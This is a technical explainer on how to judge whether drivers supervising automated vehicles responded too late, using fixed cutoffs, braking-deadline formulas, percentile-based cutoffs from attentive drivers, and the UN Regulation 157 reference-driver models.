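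A cutoff fixed in advance also gives some protection against hindsight. An investigator who knows that a car crashed will be tempted to call a response of 0.9 seconds slow. If the limit was set at one second before anyone saw the recording, the investigator has to argue for an exception.

Researchers can also compare results across studies that use the same number, the same start point and the same action to stop the clock.

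Even then, the score doesn't show how late drivers responded. If they took 1.1 to 1.5 seconds to respond to one warning and 2.6 to 3.8 seconds to respond to another, both warnings would score zero.

One second is a reasonable dividing line between prompt and slow reactions when the car drifts without an alert. A driver who responds within a second of the drift becoming visible was probably watching the road. The guideline fails when there is an alert. In the research that Becker and colleagues cite, disengaged drivers began to steer an average of about 0.7 seconds after a sound or vibration, so a fast response to an alert is weak evidence that the driver was supervising.

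With silent failures, the error tends to go the other way. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, an experiment on steering failures, found that drivers' response times, how much those times varied, and how drivers corrected the steering all depended on the severity of the failure and on their mental load. A fixed cutoff will therefore tend to pass drivers who had severe failures and fail drivers who had mild ones, even if both groups were equally attentive.

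Hand and foot position also affects how quickly a driver can respond. A driver whose hands are already on the wheel can start to steer sooner than one who has to reach for it, and some systems allow drivers to take their hands off. Applying the same one-second limit to these drivers penalises them for using the system as its maker intended. The FAA's guidance varies the delay, allowing none for a pilot who is steering by hand and three seconds for one who is cruising on autopilot.

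The one-second guideline also doesn't account for urgency, since it is the same whether the driver has one second to spare or ten. The FAA shortens its allowance as the aircraft nears the ground because the pilot is paying closer attention, not because there is less time, so the time available has to be calculated separately.

An analyst who still wants to use one second can best defend it by measuring from the first visible cue to the first deliberate steering or pedal input, and by applying it only to failures that are sudden and easy to see. There is no good reason to expect a response within a second to a slow drift or a silent switch-off, and taking longer is very weak evidence that the driver was not doing the job.

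## Computing the last moment at which action would have helped

A driver who brakes for a stationary obstacle avoids it only if the car has enough road left to stop. An investigator who knows the speed, the distance and how hard the car can brake can therefore work out the last moment at which braking would have prevented the collision.

### Braking for a stationary obstacle

Suppose the car is travelling at speed $v$ when the clock starts, the obstacle is at distance $d$, and the brakes slow the car at a steady rate $a$. The car needs $v^2/(2a)$ metres to stop. Whatever distance remains is road it can cover at full speed before the driver has to brake, and dividing that distance by the speed gives the deadline:

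$$t_{\text{last}} = \frac{d - v^2/(2a)}{v} = \frac{d}{v} - \frac{v}{2a}$$

In the second version, $d/v$ is the time to collision and $v/(2a)$ is half the time the car takes to stop. If the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed, the same formula works with the closing speed in place of $v$.

In two invented cases, a car is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and its automation has missed a stopped lorry. The brakes instantly produce a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, which is near the limit for an ordinary car on dry asphalt, so the car needs 39 metres to stop.

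In one case the lorry is 100 metres away when the failure starts. The car can travel 61 metres before it must brake to avoid a collision, so the last effective moment is 2.4 seconds after the failure starts. The driver brakes at 1.5 seconds, which is late by a one-second cutoff, but stops 23 metres short of the lorry.

In the other case the lorry is 55 metres away, which leaves 16 metres to spare and a last effective moment of 0.6 seconds. This driver brakes at 0.9 seconds, an immediate response by the same cutoff. By then the car has covered 22.5 metres and has 32.5 left, so it reaches the lorry at

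$$\sqrt{25^2 - 2 \times 8 \times 32.5} \approx 10 \text{ metres per second}$$

The one-second cutoff passes the driver who crashed and fails the one who didn't.

Braking after the last effective moment can still make a crash less severe. Without any braking, the car in the 55-metre case would have hit the lorry at 25 metres per second, and slowing to 10 metres per second removes about five-sixths of its kinetic energy. To judge whether an earlier response would have made the injuries less serious, the investigator needs the impact speed as well as the last effective moment.

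Small errors in the inputs matter a great deal when the deadline is short. If the car in the 55-metre case was travelling at 27 metres per second instead of 25, the last effective moment falls from 0.64 to 0.35 seconds. At 25 metres per second, an error of 5 metres in the distance shifts that moment by 0.2 seconds.

### Brake build-up and wet roads

Real brakes take time to reach full force, partly because the driver takes time to press the pedal. If the deceleration rises steadily over a build-up time $T$, the stopping distance becomes

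$$\frac{v^2}{2a} + \frac{vT}{2} - \frac{aT^2}{24}$$

The last term is tiny for short build-up times, so the last effective moment comes about $T/2$ earlier. The table applies a half-second build-up to the two cases, along with a wet road where the car can brake at only 5 metres per second squared.

| Conditions | 100 m: last effective moment | 100 m: driver brakes at 1.5 s | 55 m: last effective moment | 55 m: driver brakes at 0.9 s |
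|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, instant braking | 2.4 s | Stops 23 m short | 0.6 s | Hits at 10 m/s |
| Dry, 0.5 s build-up | 2.2 s | Stops 17 m short | 0.4 s | Hits at 14 m/s |
| Wet, instant braking | 1.5 s | Stops just as it reaches the lorry | −0.3 s | Hits at 17 m/s |
| Wet, 0.5 s build-up | 1.3 s | Hits at 8 m/s | −0.5 s | Hits at 19 m/s |

A negative value means that braking the instant the failure began would not have prevented the crash, so it makes little sense to blame the crash on a slow response to the failure.

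Drivers may take longer than half a second to reach full braking. *Modeling Driver Behavior during Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures* (McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues, 2021) fitted a simple curve to the braking of 64 drivers who were supervising a car in a simulated platoon. When the car ahead braked hard, the best fit was a deceleration that grew by 4.25 metres per second squared each second until it reached 7.4, which takes about 1.7 seconds. With those values, the car in the 100-metre case needs 63 metres to stop, so its last effective moment is just under 1.5 seconds. The driver who braked at 1.5 seconds hits the lorry at about 3 metres per second. The verdict on a dry road therefore depends on whether the analyst assumes the best possible braking or the way people usually brake.

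Bad weather probably affects the driver as well as the tyres. McDonald and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and found that bad weather was associated with longer takeover times and more crashes, so on a wet road, where the deadline comes sooner, the driver may also respond later.

### Time to line crossing

For a lane drift, the equivalent of time to collision is time to line crossing, the car's distance from the line divided by its sideways speed. In the invented drift used throughout, it was 2.4 seconds. The driver also needs room to stop the sideways movement. If $u$ is the sideways speed (0.25 metres per second in that drift) and the steering correction produces a sideways acceleration $a_s$, the last effective moment comes $u/(2a_s)$ before the car would otherwise cross the line. With a gentle correction of 1 metre per second squared, that is about 0.1 seconds, so the deadline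 is 2.3 seconds. The driver steered at 1.4 seconds, with almost 0.9 seconds to spare.

This simple division goes wrong on bends. A car that stops steering carries straight on while the lane curves away from it, so its sideways speed relative to the lane starts at zero and grows. At the moment of failure, dividing by the sideways speed gives an infinite time to line crossing. It is better to use the geometry. After travelling $s$ metres, the car is about $s^2/(2R)$ from its proper path, where $R$ is the radius of the bend. If the line is $x$ metres to the side at the start, the car crosses it after

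$$t \approx \frac{\sqrt{2Rx}}{v}$$

*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* gives two examples for typical British roads with lanes 3.65 metres wide. The time to line crossing is 1.6 seconds on a rural bend with a radius of 500 metres at 60 mph, and 2.7 seconds on a motorway bend with a radius of 2,000 metres at 70 mph. Both times are calculated for a car treated as a single point in the middle of the lane. The wheels of a car 1.8 metres wide would reach the line after about 1.1 and 1.9 seconds.

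Crossing a lane marking isn't always harmful. If there is an empty hard shoulder on the other side, the investigator may prefer to compute when the car would leave the tarmac. If there is an oncoming lorry, the relevant deadline is the last moment at which the driver could have avoided it.

### Late takeovers and late avoidance

If the physical deadline decides whether there is a crash, when the driver starts to avoid the danger should matter more than when the driver switches off the automation. Louw, Markkula and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Coming Back into the Loop*, a simulator study of 75 drivers on a motorway. For 100 seconds before each event, some drivers had a clear view, while simulated fog partly or completely hid the road from others. Some also did a quiz or a number-repeating task. Then any fog cleared and a flashing symbol indicated that the system was uncertain. Drivers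 had to decide for themselves whether to step in. In two of the six events, the car ahead braked hard three seconds after the symbol appeared.

Takeover time ran from the moment the fog cleared until the driver switched off the automation with a button, the brake or a turn of the wheel. Action time ran from the same moment until the driver began braking or steering clearly meant to avoid the crash. The researchers measured these separately because many drivers touched the wheel or pressed the brake without starting to avoid anything.

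| Group | Mean takeover time | Mean action time |
|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 3.70 s | 4.95 s |
| Clear view, number task | 4.11 s | 4.93 s |
| Light fog | 4.13 s | 4.68 s |
| Heavy fog, quiz | 4.39 s | 4.96 s |
| Heavy fog | 4.53 s | 5.10 s |

Drivers who had seen less of the road took over later, but the differences in action time were small enough to be due to chance. Drivers with a clear view typically waited more than a second after taking over before responding to the car ahead.

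Of the 124 cases that Louw and colleagues could analyse, 16 ended in a collision. Starting to avoid the danger late predicted a collision, but a long takeover time did not. The researchers measured lateness by inverse time to collision (one divided by the time to collision), which rises as the danger grows. In every collision, the driver began to act only after this measure had passed about 0.3 per second, equivalent to a time to collision of 3.3 seconds.

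The 16 drivers who crashed all braked without steering. Others who acted just as late steered and avoided a crash, because a car at motorway speed can usually swerve around an obstacle after it is too late to stop. All the collisions happened in the first of the two critical events. In the second, five drivers acted after the 0.3 mark and none crashed, perhaps because they had learned to steer.

The 0.3 figure applies to this scenario and would make a poor general limit. In the hypothetical 100-metre case, the driver brakes when inverse time to collision is 0.4 and still stops with room to spare on a dry road. A car ahead that keeps braking is harder to deal with than a stationary one at the same inverse time to collision, because the closing speed keeps rising while the driver responds. The experiment also did not test silent failures, since the drivers had the uncertainty symbol and a collision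 alarm.

Other experimenters have varied the time available directly. In *Emergency, Automation Off*, 30 distracted drivers lost the automation 2, 5 or 8 seconds before a hazard. An earlier run of the same design used 27 drivers with no other task. The drivers were travelling at 45 mph when a voice announced that the automation was off, at the instant it disengaged, and they then had to steer through a lane closure on a bend. In the earlier run, three of the nine drivers who had 2 seconds went out of their lane, while all 18 who had 5 or 8 seconds stayed in it.

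The formula helps to explain the gap. At 45 mph, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, a driver 2 seconds from the hazard has 0.7 seconds to start an emergency stop, while a driver 5 seconds away has 3.7 seconds. But nine people per group are too few to show where between 2 and 5 seconds drivers start to have trouble, and most of the drivers with 2 seconds coped by steering. Extra time could also confuse drivers, as some with 8 seconds could not yet see the roadworks and did not understand why the automation had stopped.

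### A fixed reaction time or a fixed safety margin

Suppose a lane-keeping system fails twice, and the car would cross the line 3 seconds after the first failure and 7 seconds after the second. If the driver always needs 1.5 seconds to react, the car will have 1.5 seconds left before it crosses in the first case and 5.5 in the second. If the driver instead waits until the car is 1.5 seconds from the line, the response will come 1.5 seconds after the failure in the first case and 5.5 in the second.

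Researchers can tell these habits apart by plotting the time to line crossing when the driver takes over against the time to line crossing when the failure began. The slope is 1 if drivers take over after a fixed reaction time, because each extra second they had at the start is still left at takeover, and 0 if they take over at a fixed safety margin.

*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* reports this test with 20 people in a simulator. The car drove round a tight bend at 8 metres per second, and at some point its steering developed a small, constant error without any alert. Drivers held the wheel loosely and took over by pulling a paddle behind it. The 28 different failures would have taken the car off the road after 2.2 to 19.5 seconds.

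The slope was 0.36. For each extra second available, drivers took about 0.64 seconds longer to respond and kept 0.36 seconds more in hand. The fitted line gives these averages for the four failures that each driver met repeatedly without a second task:

| Time to line crossing at failure | Response time | Time left at takeover | Typical spread in one driver's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s | 0.2 s |
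| 4.7 s | 2.7 s | 2.0 s | 0.4 s |
| 7.1 s | 4.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.6 s |
| 9.6 s | 5.8 s | 3.8 s | 0.7 s |

A one-second cutoff would count the average response as late in every row of the table, even though the slowest responses left the largest margins. When drivers had no second task, everyone who took over did so before the car left the lane. Across the whole experiment, the car left the road in only 0.25% of trials.

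About 61% of the variation in the predicted margins came from differences among each driver's own responses, and about 35% from differences between drivers. One slow response to a mild failure is therefore weak evidence of how attentive that driver usually is.

Some drivers take over before the car reaches the lane line but still too late to stay in the lane, because the car needs time to turn. To predict how often this would happen, the researchers treated any takeover with less than half a second left as a failure. The actual cutoff was not sharp, since one driver stayed in the lane after taking over with 0.46 seconds left, while another left it after taking over with 0.9 seconds left.

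For a failure with a time to line crossing of 2 seconds, the model predicted that 1.3% of takeovers would come too late, or 4.4% when drivers also had to listen for target letters. Those are best-case figures, because the drivers expected failures and had nothing else to look at. Drivers who don't expect to take over tend to be about a second slower. With that second added, the model predicted that the car would leave its lane in more than three-quarters of failures on the rural and motorway bends described earlier. This extrapolates a long way from 20 mostly young people driving at 18 mph, but it gives a fair idea of how little spare time there is.

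### Why braking follows urgency

Drivers without automation show a similar pattern on real roads. In *A farewell to brake reaction times?* (2016), Markkula, Engström and colleagues studied recordings of 116 crashes and 241 near-crashes in which a car, lorry or bus closed on the vehicle ahead. They measured urgency by dividing looming, the rate at which the vehicle ahead grows in the driver's view, by that vehicle's apparent size. The result is close to the inverse of the time to collision.

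Most drivers began to brake within a second of the ratio reaching 0.2 per second, or about 5 seconds from collision. Of the 142 drivers who had looked away and looked back after that point, 141 braked within a second, and the average was 0.42 seconds. Timing varied more among the 122 drivers who already had their eyes on the road. Of these, 80 braked within a second of the threshold, 20 braked before it and 22 took longer.

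The usual assumption that drivers react to brake lights fits these events badly. In 59% of them, the brake lights of the vehicle ahead were on the whole time, and in 7% they never came on. In the rest, the driver usually braked more than a second after the lights came on, and sometimes five or six seconds later.

Markkula and colleagues conclude that a reaction time measured from the start of a hazard mostly shows how quickly the situation became urgent. In simulator experiments that varied speeds and gaps within the same basic scenario, average reaction times ranged from about 1 to 3 seconds.

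The recordings contain only crashes and near-crashes, so they leave out drivers who braked early enough to avoid both. This probably exaggerates how long people wait. But selection is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because a model built from the recordings accounted for 73% of the variation in average reaction times across four simulator experiments, which were not limited to crashes and near-crashes.

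Drivers also built up their braking faster when the situation was more urgent, so using a single build-up time for every crash is a simplification. *Corrigendum to "A farewell to brake reaction times?"* (Markkula, Engström and colleagues, 2019) changed the unit of the published rates from metres per second cubed to g per second, which makes every rate nearly ten times higher, so anyone using the rates should check the unit. At 1 g per second, a car reaches a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared in 0.8 seconds, compared with 8 seconds at 1 metre per second cubed.

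One explanation for the timing is the gradual build-up of evidence described earlier. In the version that McDonald and colleagues fitted to supervising drivers, the evidence $A$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,\varepsilon(t) - M + \text{noise}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the looming the driver sees and the looming the driver expects, and $k$ and $M$ are constants. The driver brakes when $A$ reaches 1. The best fit had $k = 7.7$ and $M = -0.3$. Ignoring the noise, a steady difference of 0.1 per second would make the driver brake after about 0.9 seconds, and a difference of 0.4 after about 0.3 seconds.

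This model matched the observed braking times better than a fixed distribution of reaction times did. In the same experiment, drivers responded faster in more urgent situations, but McDonald and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between silent failures and failures with an alert. They had told the drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay focused, so they regard this as a best case for silent failures. They also excluded the 11 of 256 drives that ended in a crash. Those drives probably include some of the latest responses, which matter most for judging whether a driver responded too late.

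Older crash simulations drew a reaction time at random and then applied a set braking pattern. *A quantitative driver model of pre-crash brake onset and control* (2017) instead makes both the start of braking and its strength depend on the situation. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models the first seconds after a driver takes over. Its simulated driver misjudges distances slightly, is wary of objects that quickly grow larger in view, and acts after a short delay. The model adjusts these traits in response to what the real driver does. In a test with 41 drivers, it predicted more of the hazardous takeovers, and predicted them earlier, than versions that did not adjust.

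These models could replace the formula's ideal braking with the way people actually brake. The answer would then be a probability, such as a 70% chance that a driver who started braking at 1.5 seconds would have stopped. That is more realistic but harder to use as a deadline.

### Weaknesses of the method

The last effective moment depends on the action considered, so the choice of action can reverse the verdict. In the 55-metre case, suppose the driver could steer around the lorry by moving 2 metres sideways with an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared. That takes about 0.9 seconds, so the last effective moment is about 1.3 seconds for steering, compared with 0.6 seconds for braking. The driver who acted at 0.9 seconds was too late to stop but in time to swerve, provided the next lane was empty and the driver knew it. An investigator should compute the deadline for each manoeuvre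 that was available. Steering deserves particular attention because 68 of the 124 responses that Louw and colleagues analysed were mainly steering.

The braking level is also a choice. Assuming 8 metres per second squared means assuming that the driver brakes as hard as the car allows, which many people don't do. This sets a later deadline, so fewer responses count as too late than if the investigator assumes 5. If the surface and tyres are uncertain, it is more honest to give a range of braking levels, and to call the response too late only if it missed the deadline at every level in that range.

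The method also counts lucky escapes as timely. In the 100-metre case, a driver who happened to look up from a phone at 2.3 seconds and braked hard would stop a few metres from the lorry and be judged in time. That verdict is correct, since the driver avoided the crash, but it isn't evidence of careful driving.

A driver who avoids the crash only by a violent manoeuvre also passes this test. As a general guide, a rapid evasive manoeuvre in the recordings that Markkula and colleagues used counts as a near-crash if the driver brakes harder than 0.5 g, about 4.9 metres per second squared. The driver who braked at 1.5 seconds needed 5.0 metres per second squared to stop in the available distance, so even this response, which looked comfortable, was close to the threshold. Hard braking can also injure passengers or cause the car behind to hit the braking car.

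An analyst can show the difference by reporting the deceleration that the driver needed at the moment of response, $v^2/(2(d - vt))$, where $t$ is the response time. In the 100-metre case, it is 4.2 metres per second squared for a response at 1.0 seconds, 5.0 at 1.5, 6.3 at 2.0 and 7.8 at 2.4. All four responses would have been in time on a dry road, but on the wet road the drivers who responded at 2.0 and 2.4 seconds would have hit the lorry.

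## Setting the cutoff from how attentive drivers respond

The last effective moment does not show whether a careful person would have acted by then. To find out, an analyst can put careful people through the same event and see where the driver's response falls among theirs.

The comparison drivers either drive without automation or supervise it attentively. The analyst times all of them from the same start point to the same kind of action and uses a chosen percentile of their response times as the cutoff. The 85th percentile, for example, is the time by which 85% of them had responded. The analyst includes drivers who never responded and ranks them as slower than everyone who did.

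### Mean, 85th percentile or 95th percentile

A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve, often fits response times well, including their long tail of slow ones. In an invented example, attentive drivers have a median response time of 1.2 seconds and the logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.4. The share of these drivers who count as late under a cutoff $c$ is

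$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(c/1.2)}{0.4}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table also includes an invented group of distracted drivers, with a median of 2.2 seconds and the same spread.

| Cutoff | Attentive drivers labelled late | Distracted drivers labelled late |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 68% | 98% |
| 1.3 s (mean of attentive drivers) | 42% | 91% |
| 1.5 s | 29% | 83% |
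| 1.8 s (85th percentile) | 15% | 68% |
| 2.0 s | 10% | 59% |
| 2.3 s (95th percentile) | 5% | 45% |

The mean response time makes a poor cutoff because a large share of ordinary drivers are slower than average. Here the share is 42% rather than half because a few very slow drivers pull the mean above the median. The mean is good for comparing two groups, since it uses every response and an analyst can estimate it from a small sample.

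Traffic engineers often set speed limits near the 85th percentile of the speeds they measure, on the assumption that most drivers behave sensibly. The same assumption could justify an 85th-percentile cutoff for response times. With that cutoff, about two-thirds of the distracted drivers in the example would be judged too late, but so would about one attentive driver in seven.

The 95th percentile suits a judgement that could harm somebody, since it wrongly labels only one attentive driver in twenty as late. However, more than half of the distracted drivers pass. The 95th percentile is also hard to estimate from the small groups that most experiments use. With 20 drivers, there is a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$) that even the slowest is faster than the true 95th percentile.

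The chance that a late driver was distracted also depends on how common distraction is. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 drivers were distracted. With the mean as the cutoff, about 470 drivers would be late, but only 91 of them would be distracted. With the 95th percentile as the cutoff, about 90 would be late and half of them would be distracted, so a late response alone would still be weak evidence of distraction.

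A reaction-time percentile from one event may not fit another. *Augmented Driver Behavior Models for High-Fidelity Simulation Study of Crash Detection Algorithms* (2022) cites a 95th-percentile perception-reaction time of 1.6 seconds from Olson and colleagues and uses it as a constant for simulated drivers. A cutoff of 1.6 seconds would judge the average attentive driver too late in three of the four silent steering failures in the previous section.

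It is best to report results under several cutoffs, since no percentile is right for every purpose. In the example, a driver who responds after 1.7 seconds is late under the first three cutoffs in the table and in time under the rest. The analyst can add that the driver was slower than about 81% of attentive drivers, which is more informative than any single label. The choice of cutoff matters little if the verdict is the same under every reasonable one, and if the verdict changes, readers can see that it depends on a convention.

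### An average used as the safe limit

Ansar and Farooq (2024), in *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality*, used the average response time as a cutoff. They recorded 304 takeovers by 104 people in virtual reality. In some, the system asked the driver to resume control, and the driver responded by pulling a trigger behind the steering wheel. The mean response time was 2.63 seconds.

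These drivers knew what would happen and what they had to do, so the researchers multiplied their mean response time by 1.35 to estimate the mean for drivers taken by surprise. This correction factor came from earlier work on Level 3 response times and gave 3.55 seconds. They treated responses up to 3.55 seconds as safe and longer ones as unsafe.

The limit is therefore an estimate of how long the average surprised driver would take, and nobody in the experiment was surprised in that sense. If surprised drivers' times were spread as in the invented example, 42% of those drivers would take longer than the average and count as unsafe. An engineer who used 3.55 seconds as the time budget for a takeover would leave the same 42% without enough time.

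Ansar and Farooq do not say whether they also multiplied each driver's time by 1.35 before comparing it with the limit. If they did, about 42% of drivers would be unsafe with the same spread, but only about 17% would be if the original times were compared with the raised limit.

The data also don't justify calling the slower responses "unsafe". The researchers left out runs that ended in a crash when they modelled safe and unsafe times, so the analysis cannot show whether drivers who took longer than 3.55 seconds crashed more often. The limit doesn't account for how much time each driver had. Drivers who had experienced a change of control before were more likely to be classed as safe, but this only shows that they tended to respond faster.

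With a percentile limit, the researchers would have labelled fewer ordinary drivers unsafe. To connect that label with danger, they would also have needed to compare each response with the last moment when it could still have been effective.

### Who belongs in the comparison group

The choice of comparison drivers can matter more than the choice of percentile. In *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?*, Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues (2019) compared two kinds of cruise control in a moving simulator. Conventional cruise control holds a set speed and never brakes for the vehicle ahead, while the adaptive system they tested kept a gap of 2.5 seconds.

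The 49 drivers followed a van at 100 km/h, first with the conventional system and then with the adaptive one. The van braked six times in each drive. In the third and sixth events of the second drive, the adaptive system did not respond and gave no warning.

Drivers braked later when the adaptive system failed than when they used conventional cruise control, where they always had to brake for themselves. With both systems, they braked sooner when the van braked harder. The table shows roughly when the average driver would brake, counting from the moment the van starts to brake. The times come from the equations of the models that Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues fitted to the first events, without the random variation, so the measured averages would differ somewhat.

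| Van's deceleration | Conventional cruise control | Adaptive cruise control, silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m/s² | 3.0 s | 4.8 s |
| 3.5 m/s² | 2.8 s | 4.5 s |
| 4.0 m/s² | 2.6 s | 4.2 s |

Adding the random variation back spreads the times in the middle column by only a few tenths of a second, so the 95th percentile for conventional cruise control would fall between 3 and 4 seconds. By that cutoff, the average driver supervising the adaptive system would be late in every row, despite responding as quickly as is typical for drivers supervising that system.

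The fairer comparison depends partly on why supervising drivers are slower. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues tested two explanations. In one, drivers expect the adaptive system to brake and respond only when what they see departs from that expectation. In the other, monitoring lowers drivers' arousal, so they take longer to build up enough evidence to act.

The evidence does not settle whether low arousal or drivers' expectations explain the delay. The low-arousal model fitted the data somewhat better, but only after the researchers re-estimated one of its parameters from the adaptive drive. The expectation model predicted the average delay using only values from the conventional drive. Of the 49 drivers, 27 also said that they first noticed the failure because the car did not handle the situation as they expected. Nobody measured arousal, and both explanations could be true.

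If expectation explains the delay, these drivers were giving the system a chance to do what it normally does, and it would be harsh to judge them against people who knew they had to brake. If low arousal explains it, comparing a driver with other supervisors builds a loss of alertness into the standard, but that loss would still come from the job and affect most people who do it. In either case, attentive supervisors are the fairer comparison for judging one person. Drivers without automation are a better comparison when assessing whether the system makes driving more dangerous.

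The analyst also needs to identify attentive drivers without using their response times. Excluding slow drivers because they must have been inattentive would be circular, and it would shorten the cutoff. Eye-tracking from the seconds before the failure is better evidence, though it can't show whether a driver was thinking about something else. In the test-track crashes described earlier, nearly all the drivers had their eyes on the road.

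Age and experience matter too. In Ansar and Farooq's data, students made 226 of the 304 takeovers and people aged 40 to 65 made 20, so the group would be a poor comparison for a 60-year-old driver. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues recruited only people who did not use adaptive cruise control in their own cars. This kept experience with other systems from affecting the results, but makes them less useful for judging someone who has supervised the same car for years.

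The comparison drivers must also face similar urgency. In a 2017 experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when the system asked them to without any urgency. Drivers with no reason to hurry may finish what they are doing first, so if the cutoff were a high percentile of those times, almost no response in an emergency would count as too late.

### Surprise, practice and the test setting

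Drivers respond faster in most experiments than they would on an ordinary journey, because people who know they are in a study expect something to happen. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues had a rough measure of this effect. Before their experiment, they fitted a model to five earlier simulator studies in which a vehicle ahead braked unexpectedly, using only each driver's first such event. Average braking times ranged from 1.04 to 3.32 seconds, largely because the speeds, gaps and braking differed between studies.

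The model predicted braking times 0.7 to 0.9 seconds longer than those in the new experiment. One likely reason is that drivers in the new experiment met the same kind of event repeatedly. The van also always braked where the road narrowed to one lane, which may have helped them predict it. The gap can't be attributed to surprise alone, because the earlier studies also used different vehicles and scenarios.

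Practice still affected braking during the experiment. Drivers braked later at the adaptive system's first failure than at its second, but there was no such difference with conventional cruise control. As with the repeated failures described earlier, the first result is the better guide to real driving. But drivers had already spent a whole drive braking for the same van before the first failure, so the researchers warn that their models may underestimate the delay.

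Analysts sometimes correct for expectation instead of measuring surprised drivers, and the result depends on whether they multiply or add. Ansar and Farooq multiplied by 1.35. The experiment on steering failures in the previous section added about a second. At the 95th percentile in the invented example, multiplying gives 3.1 seconds and adding gives 3.3. At the median, they give 1.6 and 2.2 seconds, so the two corrections differ more for typical drivers than for slow ones.

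In *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, Witt, Raisch and colleagues at BMW avoided some of the artificiality of a simulator by testing 20 drivers on a motorway near Phoenix, Arizona. Their modified car imitated a hands-free Level 2 system. A trained safety driver in the passenger seat had a second set of pedals and could make the car drift towards the hard shoulder. The first drift came with an urgent warning and the second was silent.

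The researchers used video to time each driver from the start of the sideways movement to the first hand contact and the first steering input. They had usable recordings of 18 drivers, whose response times ranged from 0.42 to 1.44 seconds and were slower without the warning. Drivers started to steer almost as soon as they touched the wheel. Practice should have made the second drift easier, so the experiment may understate how much the warning helped.

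Every driver brought both drifts under control, although several crossed the line with one wheel and the safety driver sometimes helped steady the car afterwards. The slowest response would still count as late under a one-second cutoff, even though the researchers had made sure the driver was paying attention.

The safety driver triggered a drift only when the driver was attentive and nothing was in the car's path. Real failures can happen when a driver is tired or looking elsewhere, so 1.44 seconds cannot serve as an upper limit for ordinary supervision. But the empty shoulder gave drivers little reason to hurry, and in a follow-up, Witt and colleagues found that drivers responded faster when the car drifted near another object. A cutoff based on the empty shoulder might therefore be lenient for a driver beside a barrier and strict for one who was less alert.

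BMW's response times were much shorter than those in the van experiment, but this doesn't show that people respond faster on real roads. A sudden drift is easier to notice than a gap that closes gradually, and the van experiment timed braking instead of steering. To measure the effect of real roads, researchers would need to run the same failure with similar drivers in both settings.

The study setting could make the cutoff too short or too long. Drivers in a simulator may take more risks because they face no physical danger, or may respond quickly because nothing else is going on. On a test track, the car moves as a real one does, but drivers may trust the staff to keep them safe. Drivers on a real road may trust a safety driver in the same way. Until someone has measured how much the setting changes responses to the failure in question, giving a range of cutoffs is more honest than adding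 a fixed correction.

### The reference driver in UN Regulation 157

Some regulators use a simulated careful driver instead of timing a group of people. United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) Regulation 157 sets rules for automated lane keeping systems, a Level 3 technology. An annex contains two models of a "competent and careful" human driver to help judge whether the automated system should have avoided a crash. If the simulated driver avoids it, the crash counts as preventable. UNECE expects automated systems to avoid some crashes that the simulated driver cannot.

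The models cover three situations: another vehicle cutting in, the vehicle ahead leaving the lane and revealing something in the road, and the vehicle ahead braking suddenly. The simulated driver can only brake.

| | Performance model 1 | Performance model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock starts for a vehicle cutting in | It is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | A calculated measure of risk rises above zero |
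| Time to evaluate the risk | 0.4 s | No separate time |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Braking | Reaches 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) in 0.6 s | In proportion to the risk, up to 6 m/s² |

If a car in the next lane starts to move sideways at 1 metre per second, it passes model 1's 0.375-metre mark after 0.375 seconds, and the simulated driver finishes evaluating the risk at 0.775 seconds. Provided the time to collision is under 2 seconds, the driver starts to brake at 1.525 seconds and reaches full braking at 2.125 seconds.

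The response time is 1.15 seconds when measured from the 0.375-metre mark, so a one-second cutoff would classify the regulation's careful driver as late. The same cutoff would classify the response as immediate if timing began at the end of the risk evaluation, because the response time would then be 0.75 seconds. Anyone who quotes 0.75 seconds as a careful driver's reaction time needs to state the starting point.

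*Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) derives a shorter delay from the same regulation. It turns a separate clause, on the collisions that the automated system must avoid, into a model that brakes at 6 metres per second squared after 0.35 seconds. That delay is for a machine, so it would be wrong to hold a person to it. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) still applies model 2 with the 0.75-second delay.

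Neither model can be applied to a supervising driver without changes. Both are meant for judging a system that lets its driver look away, in situations that another vehicle causes. A supervising driver whose own car fails silently has to notice that the car isn't responding, and neither model includes time for that. They also leave out lane drifts and phantom braking.

Even for their intended purpose, the models match real drivers poorly. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) reconstructed 38 near-crashes on American roads in which another vehicle cut in. It then replaced each driver's braking with the models' responses. Without any response, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

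Model 1 braked in 34 of the events, and in 27 of those it braked later than the real driver. Its median delay compared with the real drivers was half a second, and it crashed three times. Model 2 avoided every crash, but it braked earlier than the real driver in 28 of the 38 events, sometimes by more than two seconds. In one event it braked for a vehicle two lanes away.

Olleja and colleagues attribute much of model 1's lateness to its delays, which stay the same however quickly the other vehicle moves across. All three crashes involved a vehicle moving sideways relatively fast. Real drivers tend to respond sooner when a situation is more urgent, as the braking studies in the previous section found.

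The 38 real drivers are a somewhat stricter standard for model 1 than careful drivers in general, because the sample favours quick drivers. All 38 events were near-crashes, so a careful driver who responded half a second later and crashed would not appear in the sample. It also left out events in which distraction contributed or the driver steered instead of braking. But it is still a serious weakness that model 1 crashed where ordinary people did not.

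A reference driver can also be too quick to react. If it brakes at the slightest sideways movement, it may avoid crashes that no careful person could have avoided. Some regulators may want a test this demanding for automated systems, but it would produce unfair verdicts if applied to a person.

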